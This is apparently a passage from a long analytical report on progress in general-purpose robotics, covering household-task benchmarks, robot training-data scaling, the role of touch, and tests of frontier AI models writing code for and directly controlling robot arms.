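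Later results have changed the rating for laundry more than any other. In February, Physical Intelligence's robots had the best transfer results and could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. A later test by the company Sunday covered more garment types in several homes, with a much higher success rate. Dyna has since reported an hour-long run of laundry-room work with Dyna-2.1. Laundry probably now belongs near the top of "validated in lab," and it would move to "pilot deployment" once paying households used such a robot without remote help.

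Robots have become somewhat better at precise insertion, judging by Generalist's phone demo and the claims of learning from one demonstration. But Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, told Understanding AI that although his company has basically solved the problem of new backgrounds, new objects can still be hard. He gave the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zipper and is then given a backpack with buckles.

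The low ratings for furniture and cooking still look right. Understanding AI wrote in late summer 2026 that the most impressive demos involve tasks that take people several minutes at most, whereas assembling kitchen cabinets, for example, takes hours. Physical Intelligence's most recent model could keep a record of at most 15 minutes of its actions, as a text summary. No published result clearly changes the ratings for cables, packages and plants.

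### Demonstrations and measurements

Holson's chores, which Physical Intelligence used to test its model, were set as a competition. The 15 chores covered doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet work, with a bronze, silver and gold medal for each. To win a medal, a company had to send Holson an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot doing the chore autonomously in no more than ten times the time he had taken. The first medal went to IHMC Robotics, whose robot walked through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds. IHMC had come second in the 2015 DARPA finals, which also included a door.

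In December 2025 Physical Intelligence claimed gold in three of the five categories and silver in the other two. The medals alone are almost no evidence of reliability, because the rules did not require a success rate, and at the 52% that the company's engineers measured, a winning video takes about two tries. The engineers also found that the robots completed 72% of a chore on average, compared with 9% for the model without robot pretraining. Understanding AI reported that the robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the chores.

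Robots completed most of Holson's first set of tasks so soon that he published 15 harder ones in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* in January 2026. The new tasks include separating an egg yolk using the shell, hammering in a nail, sorting a hand of cards and putting a duvet into its cover, for which a robot is allowed 46 minutes. He dropped the rule about normal speed, joking that robot companies would never comply.

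More than seven months later, Understanding AI could not find anyone who had announced a solution to any of the tasks on Holson's list. The list includes making a bed, which Rivière and Denain count among Physical Intelligence's successes, but Holson's version is stricter, with two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows. The list also includes cooking an egg and taking out the trash, so the ratings for those two tasks probably also still stand.

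Four medals from the first round were also unclaimed in January, including one for peeling an orange without a tool, which Physical Intelligence's robot had needed. In April, GMT8 Press' newswire item *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported that a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era had peeled an orange without a tool, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's. This was another demonstration, and the claim comes from the company itself.

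In a 2025 contest on BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated set of household activities that its designers chose by asking people what they wanted robots to do, the best team fully completed 12.4% of its attempts and about 26% of the required steps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI, stated among its highlights that robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks, although no robot in the contest attempted a real one. The press then applied the figure to humanoids. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reported that they still fail about 88% of household tasks.

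The same pages of the AI Index report a score of 89.4% on RLBench, another simulated benchmark, up from about 48% in 2022. RLBench gives each policy 100 demonstrations of each of its 18 short tasks, while BEHAVIOR-1K has long tasks that require moving around a house. The choice of tasks largely determines the score, so neither percentage describes how good robots are in general. Small changes to a benchmark also matter a great deal. According to Grid Robotics, policies that scored above 90% on the LIBERO benchmark fell to around 50% on a version with altered scenes and instructions.

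### Why robots have no time horizon

Researchers have partly solved the problem of comparing unlike tasks in software. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and then works out the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. This length, called the agent's time horizon, puts fixing a typo and building a program on the same scale. According to Grid Robotics' paper, the time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and the best agents had passed ten hours by 2026. Forecasters can extend this trend, but they have no comparable one for physical work because robotics has no accepted equivalent of the time horizon.

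One reason is that testing robots takes a lot of human labor. A program can run a software task thousands of times overnight, but somebody has to put the laundry back in a heap after each attempt by a robot. Many published results therefore rest on few trials. A robot that succeeds in nine attempts out of ten could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. To establish 99.9% reliability, testers would have to watch about 3,000 attempts without a failure, which would take 111 hours of folding at Sunday's pace.

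Success is also harder to check for robots than for software, which usually comes with automatic tests. AI judges of robot videos tend to report success when the evidence is unclear, and teams use different robot bodies, rules and time limits. Grid Robotics describes a system whose success rate on a simulated benchmark fell from 47.1% to 1.0% under the benchmark's own step limit, because 97 of its 99 successes had come after the limit. General chat models can now control robot arms too, and one model's published scores on the same benchmark range from 22% to 85%, depending on the hints, tools and time it received.

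Robotics researchers have tried tournaments as a cheaper alternative. In RoboArena, volunteers run two policies against each other on real robots and pick the better one, and the results are combined into a chess-style rating. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* argues that this suits robotics because it requires fewer expensive trials. Teams soon began to exploit it, and It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some volunteered as judges but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. Even without such abuse, a tournament only ranks policies against each other, so the top-rated policy could still be unable to do a household task such as making a bed.

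*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) identifies physical intelligence as a promising area for measuring time horizons but cautions that human time may not be the best way to label the tasks. Hanging up a shirt takes a person less than a minute, but Physical Intelligence's robot couldn't do it because its gripper did not fit inside the sleeve. Folding napkins for 24 hours is a very long job for a person, but for a robot it is one short task repeated 850 times. For robots, the length of a task seems to matter less than how precise the contact has to be and how much the objects vary.

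Physical Intelligence's 52% success rate on Holson's chores is close to METR's 50% threshold, and those chores take a person between a few seconds and a few minutes. By this crude comparison, robots would have a time horizon of minutes, while that of software agents is more than ten hours. The comparison favors the robots, because they had hours of training on each chore.

### The ladder of delegable work

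In its November 2026 paper, Grid Robotics proposed a different scale, which ranks robots by how much responsibility a person can hand over to them. At L1, the robot carries out a primitive action, such as picking up a cup, and checks that it worked. At L2, it completes a task, such as making and serving coffee. At L3, it runs a workflow of tasks that depend on each other, such as making breakfast for four, where the eggs and toast have to be ready together. At L4, it holds a role, such as managing breakfast every day around the household's schedules and tastes, until someone relieves it.

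According to Grid Robotics, robots can do primitives and tasks in unstructured environments but have only begun to manage workflows, mainly in demonstrations by single companies, such as Dyna's hour-long laundry room demonstration. Grid Robotics knows of no robot that has held a role in an unstructured environment without people stepping in to fix problems. None of the benchmarks it reviewed tests a workflow whose tasks share resources and deadlines, or a role lasting days.

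The paper also sets rules for claiming a level. Testers should decide in advance what help the robot may have and what counts as finished, because a long run is weak evidence if a person keeps repairing the plan. They should state how long the work would take a skilled person, as METR does, and report the robot's own time and the human help separately. This is still a proposal, and no one has a series of results on it that a forecaster could extend.

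The ladder also leaves out dexterity. It ranks work by how much the robot has to organize, so a robot can reach a high level in easy work without being dexterous enough for some tasks at the lowest level. Dyna's robots have reached the workflow level with laundry, but by late summer 2026 nobody had announced a robot that could catch a thrown egg, which is a single primitive.

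## How much data do robots need to learn from, and where could it come from?

The web holds almost no examples of how to move a robot arm, so developers of robot foundation models have to make most of their training data themselves. Much of the disagreement about when robots will do physical work is about how much data the robots need and how fast developers can get it.

### The 100,000-year data gap

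The best-known estimate comes from Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, the long version of a *Science Robotics* editorial, Goldberg (2025) wrote that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings he knew of came to about one year. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized dataset would arrive in 100,000 years.

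Goldberg took the conversion from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence without explaining it, but arithmetic gives a similar answer. Language models read text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and an English token averages about three-quarters of a word. A training set of 15 trillion tokens would therefore contain about 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 86,000 years to read it.

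The estimate's least realistic assumption is that data collection will continue at the same rate. It also assumes that a robot needs as much experience as a language model needs text, and nobody knows whether it does. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, or 13 years nonstop, and can learn most physical jobs fairly quickly. But people start with what evolution gave them, so a robot may need more experience.

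Goldberg's comparison also treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot recording. At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 20,000 tokens an hour. A camera taking 30 pictures a second records 108,000 images in that time, but most are nearly identical to the one before, so an hour of recording could hold more useful information than an hour of text, or less.

The answer also depends on which recordings count. Ambi's machines have logged 22 years of data while sorting more than 100 million parcels, but Goldberg's one-year figure excludes that data, presumably because it all comes from parcel sorting.

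By late 2026 the largest datasets were much bigger. *HumanNet* (2026) describes LingBot, a model trained on 20,000 hours of recordings from real robots. Xiaomi used more than 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, according to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, in the newsletter topicqueue. Generalist AI trained its 2026 model, GEN-1, on half a million hours. In August Dyna Robotics (2026) announced that it had trained Dyna-2 on more than a million hours of first-person video of people, which it equated to 170 years of waking experience. That is 114 years on Goldberg's scale, which counts 24 hours a day.

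| Dataset | Source of the recordings | Hours | Nonstop years | Times smaller than 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's 2025 comparison | Teleoperated robots | about 9,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| LingBot | Real robots | 20,000 | 2.3 | 44,000 |
| Xiaomi | Handheld grippers | 100,000 | 11 | 8,800 |
| GEN-1 | Mainly wearable pincers | 500,000 | 57 | 1,800 |
| Dyna-2 | People wearing cameras | 1,000,000 | 114 | 900 |

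The gap between existing datasets and 100,000 years of data is still enormous if only recordings from robots count. It has shrunk about a hundredfold if video of people counts too, mostly because developers found a cheaper kind of data. Generalist reported in late 2025 that it was adding 10,000 hours a week, or about 60 years of data per year. At that pace, it would need nearly 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of data. A million-hour dataset would reach that size in about ten years if it doubled every year, or in about three if it grew tenfold every year.

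### Four ways to get data without working robots

Companies rarely publish what an hour of recording costs, but wages set a rough minimum for teleoperation. If an operator costs $25 an hour, and the robot, repairs and floor space add $10, an hour of data costs $35. At that rate, 100,000 years of data would cost about $31 billion and take 440,000 full-time operators a year to record. Operators also work slowly and usually can't feel what the gripper is touching, and someone has to move the robot to every new kitchen or workshop. Teleoperation does record the robot's exact camera images and joint movements, which no other human demonstration provides.

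Handheld grippers let people collect data without a robot. A person holds pincers like the ones on a robot's arm, with a camera attached, and does the task directly. The person must still be paid, but works at closer to normal speed, can feel resistance through the tool and can take it anywhere. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected over 10,000 hours of data this way for *RDT2*, aiming for a model that could control types of robot it had never trained on. Generalist's "data hands" are a wearable version, according to the news report *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. However, because no robot is involved, the recordings can include movements that a particular arm cannot make. Pincers also can't be used to teach tasks that require several fingers.

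People can record first-person video without the tool, by wearing a camera on their head. Software then estimates how the camera moved and where the joints of each hand were. Topicqueue describes an open design for a headset with under $200 of parts, or under 20 cents an hour over 1,000 hours of use. If the wearer is doing their ordinary job, the employer already pays for their time, so the remaining costs are processing the video and any payment to the worker for consenting.

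*Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) discarded about half of its 104,000 hours of footage because the hands were out of view, the tracking jumped or nothing happened. More than 40,000 of the remaining 50,000 hours came from internet videos. Goldberg had doubted that such videos would work, because recovering precise finger movements from ordinary video is very hard and he did not expect a solution in the foreseeable future. He also estimated that all of YouTube amounts to about 35,000 years of video, only a third of the data gap he had described.

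Estimates of hand movement from video are still noisy, video does not record force, and robot hands differ from human ones, so developers add some robot data after the video. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by NVIDIA, trained models on 20,854 hours of video, then on about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks at matching tables. Only models trained in both stages could learn a new task from one robot demonstration plus 100 human ones. They scored 0.88 out of 1 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing bottle caps.

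Once engineers have built the scenes, simulation can produce training data without paying people to collect it. It already works well for walking, but Goldberg notes that in manipulation an error of less than a millimeter can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Topicqueue reports on GAUGE, a test that compared three popular simulators with measurements of real objects. None was accurate for everything. The largest errors were in sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft objects, which matter a great deal in laundry and cooking.

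### Does more data make better robots?

In a scaling study, researchers train similar models on increasing amounts of data and measure how much they improve. They usually report prediction error, the distance between the model's predicted next movement and what the person or robot in a recording did. If the error falls along a smooth curve, developers can estimate the effect of more data before paying for it.

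A policy with lower prediction error does not always perform tasks better. A person may reach around a cup on the left or the right, and a policy that predicts the average of the two will knock the cup over. Small mistakes also compound once the robot is moving. So it matters whether a study tested its policies on robots or only measured prediction error.

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) did both, and several studies of first-person video have done the same since, including *EgoSteer* (2026).

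| Study | Hours of data compared | Change in prediction error | Change in robots' performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist AI, GEN-0 | Subsets of 270,000 | Fell on all 16 sets of tasks | Average success rose |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 | Fell steadily with each doubling | Average completion score on five tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.71 |
| *EgoSteer* | 0 to 9,600 | Fell | Success on 10 tasks rose |
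| Dyna Robotics, Dyna-2 | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | Fell 12% on video of people | Average score on 14 tasks rose from 20% to 53% |
| Ma and colleagues | 100 to 50,000 | Study focused on success | Simulated success with new backgrounds rose from 49% to 73% |

More data helped robots in every case, so better prediction did lead to better robot performance. But the gains in prediction are a poor guide to how much a robot will improve, or at which tasks. Dyna-2's average score more than doubled while its error on human video fell by only 12%. According to gmagazine's account of Dyna's technical report, models trained on up to 100,000 hours never turned the key of a lockbox, while the million-hour model did it in 90% of attempts. The million-hour model was the best on only nine of the 14 tasks. Dyna's announcement describes the improvement as smooth and predictable. That may be true of the average,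 but the first three models' results gave no reason to expect the fourth to turn the key.

The curves must also flatten eventually. Zheng and colleagues fitted their results with the formula

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

where L is the prediction error and D is the amount of video. They define D in hours, but that would make the error negative above about 3,000 hours, so the unit is presumably thousands of hours. Each doubling then lowers the error by about 0.002, and the error would reach zero at around 3 million hours. That's impossible, because people do the same task in different ways and no model can predict their movements perfectly. The coefficients are rounded, so the true crossing point could be several times higher or lower. The trend therefore can't continue far beyond the amounts of data that companies already have, at least for this measure of error.

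Generalist found that model size matters too. Its models with one billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. In blind comparisons on real robots, the best models had been trained on the full pretraining data and more than 550 hours of data for the tasks themselves, and they reached 99% success on some tasks. Models given a hundredth as much task data had lower success rates, though pretraining helped them most. So the company's claim that robotics is "no longer limited by data" seems premature if each new job still needs hundreds of hours of data for the best results.

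Generalist also reported that quality and diversity matter more than volume. Ma and colleagues tested diversity directly and found that success rose faster when the additional hours covered new tasks and places rather than the same ones. This is one reason to be careful with totals like those in the first table.

Researchers disagree about how useful human video is compared with robot data. In *HumanNet*, 1,000 hours of human video was about as useful as 100 hours of robot data. *HumanScale* (2026) found human video better than robot data at equal hours. Both studies measured only prediction error. Ma and colleagues measured success in simulation, where 1,000 hours of human video beat 5,000 hours of robot data. Relative to robot data, that makes an hour of human video more than 50 times as useful as it was in *HumanNet*. Their comparison used only the head camera, which may have put the robot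 data at a disadvantage, since robots usually also have cameras on their wrists. In *UniWAM* (2026), adding human video to an equal amount of robot data made results worse below about 1,000 hours and better above that.

Better methods can improve a robot's success rate more than additional hours of video. In Ma and colleagues' hardest simulated test, with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights, success rose from 21.5% with 100 hours of video to 42.9% with 50,000, or about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase. At that pace, reaching 90% would take roughly 50 billion hours. When they added wrist cameras and trained for longer, a model with essentially the same video reached 68.9%, a gain about as large as three tenfold increases in video would bring. A redesigned model that was also pretrained on robot data reached 84.6%.

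Ma and colleagues' work is the closest there is to an independent replication, although NVIDIA took part in it and also led Zheng and colleagues' study. Ma and colleagues have released their data and models, and confirmed the benefit on real robots. With an unfamiliar tablecloth or lighting, success on four tasks was 67.5% with the video and 2.5% without it, though each figure comes from only 40 attempts. They note that some other teams found limited or inconsistent gains. Neither Generalist nor Dyna has offered its dataset for the same kind of check. Topicqueue points out that Dyna designed, ran and scored its own tests. Outsiders could repeat part of the work, though, because 27 of the 39 tasks on which Dyna measured prediction error come from a public dataset.

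### Can robots learn dexterity without touch?

Video of people working doesn't record what their hands feel, no matter how many hours of it there are. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) argued that today's humanoids will not become dexterous, despite the hundreds of millions of dollars, or perhaps billions, that investors are spending on their training. Brooks was particularly skeptical of companies such as Tesla and Figure, which train robots on videos of people working. His main reason, according to Loizos (2025) in *Famed roboticist says humanoid robot bubble is doomed to burst*, is that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors and no robot has anything comparable.

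Two grips can look identical on camera even though one is about to slip. If a robot needs to distinguish them but neither its training data nor its sensors capture the difference, another million hours of video will not help.

The main reply is that robots with only cameras and joint sensors have already done things that seem to require touch. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, robots with 22-joint hands and three cameras learned to slide a single card off a tightly stacked deck, unscrew bottle caps and transfer liquid with a syringe. Dyna's key-turning robot was trained on video, with at most 10 hours of robot data per task. Physical Intelligence's robots also used only cameras for Holson's chores.

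Another reply is that most jobs may not require a humanlike hand. Generalist claims that GEN-1, using two-fingered pincers, is 99% reliable on tasks such as folding boxes. The people who recorded its training data could feel what they were holding, so their movements reflect touch even if the recordings don't. But copying those movements won't help a robot that has to react to a slip it cannot see. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 does not solve all tasks and, according to The Robot Report, that some tasks need a success rate above 99% to be useful.

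Goldberg partly sides with Brooks. In The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025), he agreed that robotics may have "lost its way" and said that tying shoelaces was still too complex for robots. Some developers are adding touch to their data. Ma and colleagues mention Being-H0.8, a model that learns from video and touch together.

The camera-only results are hard to reconcile with the claim that robots can't learn any dexterity without touch. But robots may still need touch to match people's speed and reliability at tasks where the cameras can't see what the hand is doing, such as finding keys in a bag. Most of the evidence comes from 10 or 20 attempts per task, which is too few to measure reliability.

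### Learning on the job

Goldberg's preferred solution is for robots to collect data while they work. Customers would pay for the labor, so the recordings would cost almost nothing. The recordings would also include the robot's own mistakes, which are especially useful. In *EgoSteer*, 8.3 hours of human corrections raised the average success rate on four difficult tasks from 22.5% to 62.5%.

A large fleet of robots would collect data quickly. If 10,000 robots each worked 20 hours a day for 350 days a year, they would log 70 million hours, or about 8,000 years of data, annually. Generalist, at 10,000 hours a week, would need about 135 years to collect as much. The 10,000 robots would close 8% of Goldberg's gap in a year, and 125,000 robots would close all of it. If each robot made one attempt a minute and succeeded 99% of the time, the 10,000 robots would also record 42 million failures a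 year.

If 10,000 robots folded towels, they would produce 8,000 years of data, but all of it would be about folding towels. Goldberg notes that thousands of industrial robots already work around the clock, but companies save little of the data, partly because welding the same car door over and over teaches a robot almost nothing new. Collecting varied data requires robots in many kinds of workplace, and no one will put them there unless they are useful.

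A developer could in theory pay for the fleet without customers' money, but a robot that fails half the time needs someone nearby to reset the task and clean up. At $25 an hour, 70 million hours of supervision would cost $1.75 billion a year, before counting the robots. Once a robot fails rarely enough for one person to look after dozens, supervision costs less and customers have a reason to pay for the rest. So most of the data that would make robots reliable comes after they are already fairly reliable.

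Goldberg proposes to get around this by starting with narrow jobs. Ambi's parcel-sorting machines are autonomous, but they drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps when they do. The company has used its sorting data to teach the machines to stack parcels. Waymo's cars similarly learned to merge onto highways after driving on city streets. Both companies combine learned models with what Goldberg calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning algorithms based on geometry and physics that engineers can test piece by piece. In a second Science Robotics article, described by The Robot Report, roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich set out the wider dispute over whether to rely on such engineering or on more data.

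Progress by this route may be slow. Ambi, one of Goldberg's two examples of success, gathered 22 years of data over four years, as much as between five and six machines would produce running nonstop.

Human video avoids the problem, because a worker wearing a head camera does useful work from the first day. If 10,000 workers each recorded 2,000 hours a year, they would produce 20 million hours a year. Even if half had to be thrown away, as in Ma and colleagues' dataset, the remaining 10 million hours would be ten times what Dyna used, but only about 1% of Goldberg's 100,000 years. The robots would also still need some practice of their own.

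## Can general-purpose AI models speed up robotics or run robots themselves?

Robots would need much less training data of their own if a model that has learned from text, images and code could work out how to move them. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have started to do this, although their developers train them mainly for other work. A frontier model can write the robot's software, which then runs without the model. It can also supervise a pretrained policy and override its mistakes. Or it can control the robot directly, choosing each movement from the latest camera images.

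Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared these methods in July 2026 in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026). It gave twelve models from five companies control of simulated robots, and gave some of them control of a real robot dog as well. The robot and the control method affected the results as much as the choice of model did.

### Writing the robot's software

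To write a control program, the model reads a description of the robot and the task, then writes code that turns sensor measurements into motor commands. It tests the code in a simulator and revises it based on what went wrong, often dozens of times. The finished program runs without the model, so it reacts as fast as the robot's computer allows. To train a policy instead, the model writes a formula that scores each attempt, chooses the size of the neural network and starts a long run of simulated practice.

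In Berman and colleagues' simulations, the best models wrote programs that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. No model ever got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. On simple tasks such as balancing a pole, nearly every model did worse when it trained a policy than when it wrote the controller directly, probably because training involves more decisions that can go wrong.

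In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wrote a program that plays the piano with two simulated robot hands. After 33 attempts over 34 minutes, the program scored 0.90 out of 1 on "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", on a measure that penalizes wrong and missed notes. A reference performance from a policy that had learned through practice scored 0.89. But the same program scored 0.68 when the researchers moved the tune up by two semitones, and the score on a Chopin excerpt reached only 0.60 after 150 attempts.

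In *PyRUA-Dex* (2026), Astra also developed programs through simulated practice, without human demonstrations. The programs succeeded in 81% of attempts on a benchmark for dexterous hands, compared with 40% for the best trained policy. On another benchmark, they succeeded 2.4 times as often as Astra did when it controlled the hands live. So where a good simulator exists, AI-written code can sometimes replace robot data.

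Real robots are harder to control than simulated ones. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Astra write assembly and block-stacking programs using ASPIRE, an earlier method that refines a program in simulation and then on the real arm before freezing it. The programs succeeded in 70 of 75 simulated attempts but only 3 of 25 real ones. Jia and colleagues think a frozen program can't adapt when an object is in an unexpected place or a movement goes wrong. PyRUA-Dex's programs have also played the piano and written calligraphy with real robot hands, but the researchers updated the simulation with the robot's feedback after every round.

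A lot of robotics work consists of connecting sensors and writing ordinary software, and AI has improved at this very quickly. In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers with no robotics expertise split into two teams to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team that could use Claude finished its tasks in about half the time. Claude could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave the job to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, with a researcher only plugging in the laptop and approving commands. On average, it took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it.

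The human teams were beginners, so an experienced roboticist would have been a tougher comparison. Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball but couldn't control the nudges well enough to fetch it. One of Anthropic's more experienced researchers did program the robot to bring the ball back. None of the tasks required Opus 4.7 to control the robot's joints.

Unitree, a Chinese company that makes robot dogs, wants to automate more of the work of developing robot skills. In its system, Unitree Rehearsal, AI agents search research papers, write control code, and test and train it in simulation. The best versions then run on real robots. A separate evaluation system scores the results, with human help where necessary, and the next round builds on them. As Xataka's *La carrera entre China y EEUU por los humanoides entra en otra* notes, Unitree still has to prove that this is efficient and that the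 resulting skills work in the real world.

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in November that automated self-improvement has been slower in robotics than in large AI models, according to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026). He thinks Unitree can afford to run 10,000 robots for testing, which would make slow physical trials less of a constraint. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes ENPIRE, a research system with a similar loop in which coding agents reset the scene, run a policy, check the outcome and improve the policy.

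### Supervising a pretrained policy

In this arrangement, a vision-language-action model (VLA) proposes each movement, and the general-purpose model accepts, edits or replaces it. Berman and colleagues tried this with a VLA called MolmoAct on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 kitchen-style tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Every general-purpose model completed far more tasks with the VLA than without it.

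However, every one of them also did worse than MolmoAct working alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, lost more performance than two older Claude models did because it overruled the VLA too often. Supervision helped only on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. Several models did better than the VLA on those tasks, but only Mythos Preview completed a significant share of them. Astra's help can also cause failures on tasks that the policy solves without it, according to *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026).

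A company that already has a good policy for a task has no commercial reason to add a supervisor that makes the policy worse. The supervisor would be useful for unfamiliar tasks if it could identify them.

Walking robots also need this kind of supervision, in which a pretrained policy moves the legs and the general-purpose model chooses the direction. In Anthropic's office, no model steered a robot dog around one full loop of the corridors. Models missed turns or treated them as complete when they weren't. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 classified a small trash can as out of the robot's way, and the robot walked into it, caught a leg on it and dragged the can for a couple of meters.

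### Commanding the arm directly

In direct control, the model receives camera images and the arm's position and outputs the next position and angle for the gripper. Ordinary software calculates the joint angles needed to reach that position and angle, then moves the arm. The model then receives new images, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or time runs out.

Berman and colleagues found that models completed between 0% and 5.5% of the LIBERO tasks this way. Newer models were better at reaching and grasping the right object, but an error at any stage could ruin the attempt. The models failed partly because they misjudged where things were. When the researchers let the models place a cursor on an image to find out what was there and how far away it was, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

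Astra did much better two months later. Zhang and colleagues tested it on all 42 simulated tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark, with 50 attempts at each. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, compared with 19.3% for the best of the 40 trained robot policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, managed 0.9% with the same setup. The comparison somewhat favors the general-purpose models because, unlike the trained policies, they received written descriptions of the tasks and the scoring.

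Astra's success rate varied widely between tasks. It succeeded in 60% of attempts at arranging number blocks to make the largest number, which no trained policy did more than 5% of the time. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best policy, and it never inserted tubes into a rack, which another policy did 59% of the time. On the tasks designed to test precision, it averaged 4%, compared with 20% for the best of the leading policies. Showing it a demonstration lowered its success rate, which may mean it already understood the tasks and was failing at the movements.

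Zhang and colleagues stopped testing Astra on real robot arms because it repeatedly made unsafe movements that damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. Of the 33 attempts they kept on record, one, which involved stacking bowls, succeeded completely.

Jia and colleagues had very different results with the same model on a real arm. Astra could control the arm directly or through code it wrote and ran during the task, measure distances with a depth camera and keep trying for up to two hours. It succeeded in at least 80% of attempts in seven of eight setups, which included assembling parts after watching a video, flipping dice and throwing an object at a target. In the eighth, folding both ends of a towel at once, it succeeded in three of five attempts.

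These successful attempts were slow and expensive, averaging 11 to 51 minutes and $7 to $24 in model fees, depending on the task. Folding one towel took the longest and cost the most, about as much as paying a worker $25 an hour for an hour. Jia and colleagues then grouped several movements into each request to the model and reused its position estimates. On the five setups where they tried this, average times fell to 4 to 17 minutes and average costs to $2 to $8, and Astra still succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts.

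### Is direct control doubling every two months?

The broadest test on real hardware is by Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*. They ran nine frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on six RoboDojo tasks, such as stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. Each model made 20 attempts per task at each setting, with at most 40 actions per attempt. The strongest models had mean scores of 45% to 48%. They fitted a curve to the record scores by release date, which implied that performance doubled every 53.9 days.

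That number is hard to extrapolate, mainly because scores cannot exceed 100%. A score of 48% can double only once more, which would take about eight weeks on this trend. METR's time horizons can keep growing because tasks can always get longer, but the best possible result on this benchmark is finishing six short tasks.

The score also gives credit for partial progress. Storing three objects in the safe and closing the lid counts as four steps worth 25% each, so a robot that always stored two objects and never closed the lid would score 50%. Leet and colleagues say that complete successes were relatively rare. A score that doubles from 24% to 48% might only mean that robots get about halfway through a task instead of a quarter of the way, though customers wouldn't pay for a half-finished task.

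The trend is based on a few record-setting models released over less than four months. The researchers estimate that the true doubling time is probably between 36 and 60 days. The estimate is uncertain partly because Google's Gemini 4 Argon beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by only 0.13 points. When the researchers resampled the data, they got a doubling time of around 53 days in samples where Argon still set a record and around 42 days in the others.

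Astra graded the videos, although it was also one of the contestants. If it was too generous, as AI judges of robot videos often are, the scores are too high. This would distort the trend only if Astra was more lenient toward some models than others, for instance by grading unclear results more favorably when the robot moved more confidently.

The 40-action limit also affects the results. Leet and colleagues think more actions would almost certainly raise completion rates, because the models can usually identify the next step but run out of actions. The limit probably explains much of the difference from the results of Jia and colleagues, who used the same make of arm. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were among the four weakest models under the 40-action limit, but each completed all five of its attempts at an assembly task when it could write code and take its time. The 53.9 days therefore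 partly measures how quickly models are becoming more efficient, and a different limit could change it.

Still, the five models in the stronger group came from three developers, so the improvement is not limited to one model or company. Each stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, compared with at most 25% for the other four models. In simulation, *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) found that Astra succeeded in 92% of 800 attempts at tasks that require remembering earlier events, such as counting. The highest-scoring trained policy on the leaderboard had a 61% success rate.

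Speed and cost improved as well. The best model in July completed 12.4 steps an hour, and the best in September completed 54.4. The lowest cost per step fell from $2.36 to $0.38, but the fastest model and the cheapest one are different. Multiplying the two figures for each model gives the hourly model bill for running the robot:

| Model and setting | Steps per hour | Cost per step | Cost per hour |
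|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ultrafast service | 54.4 | $4.51 | about $245 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 31.5 | $1.67 | about $53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high reasoning | 35.5 | $1.22 | about $43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.1 | $0.97 | about $7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 14 | $0.38 | about $5 |

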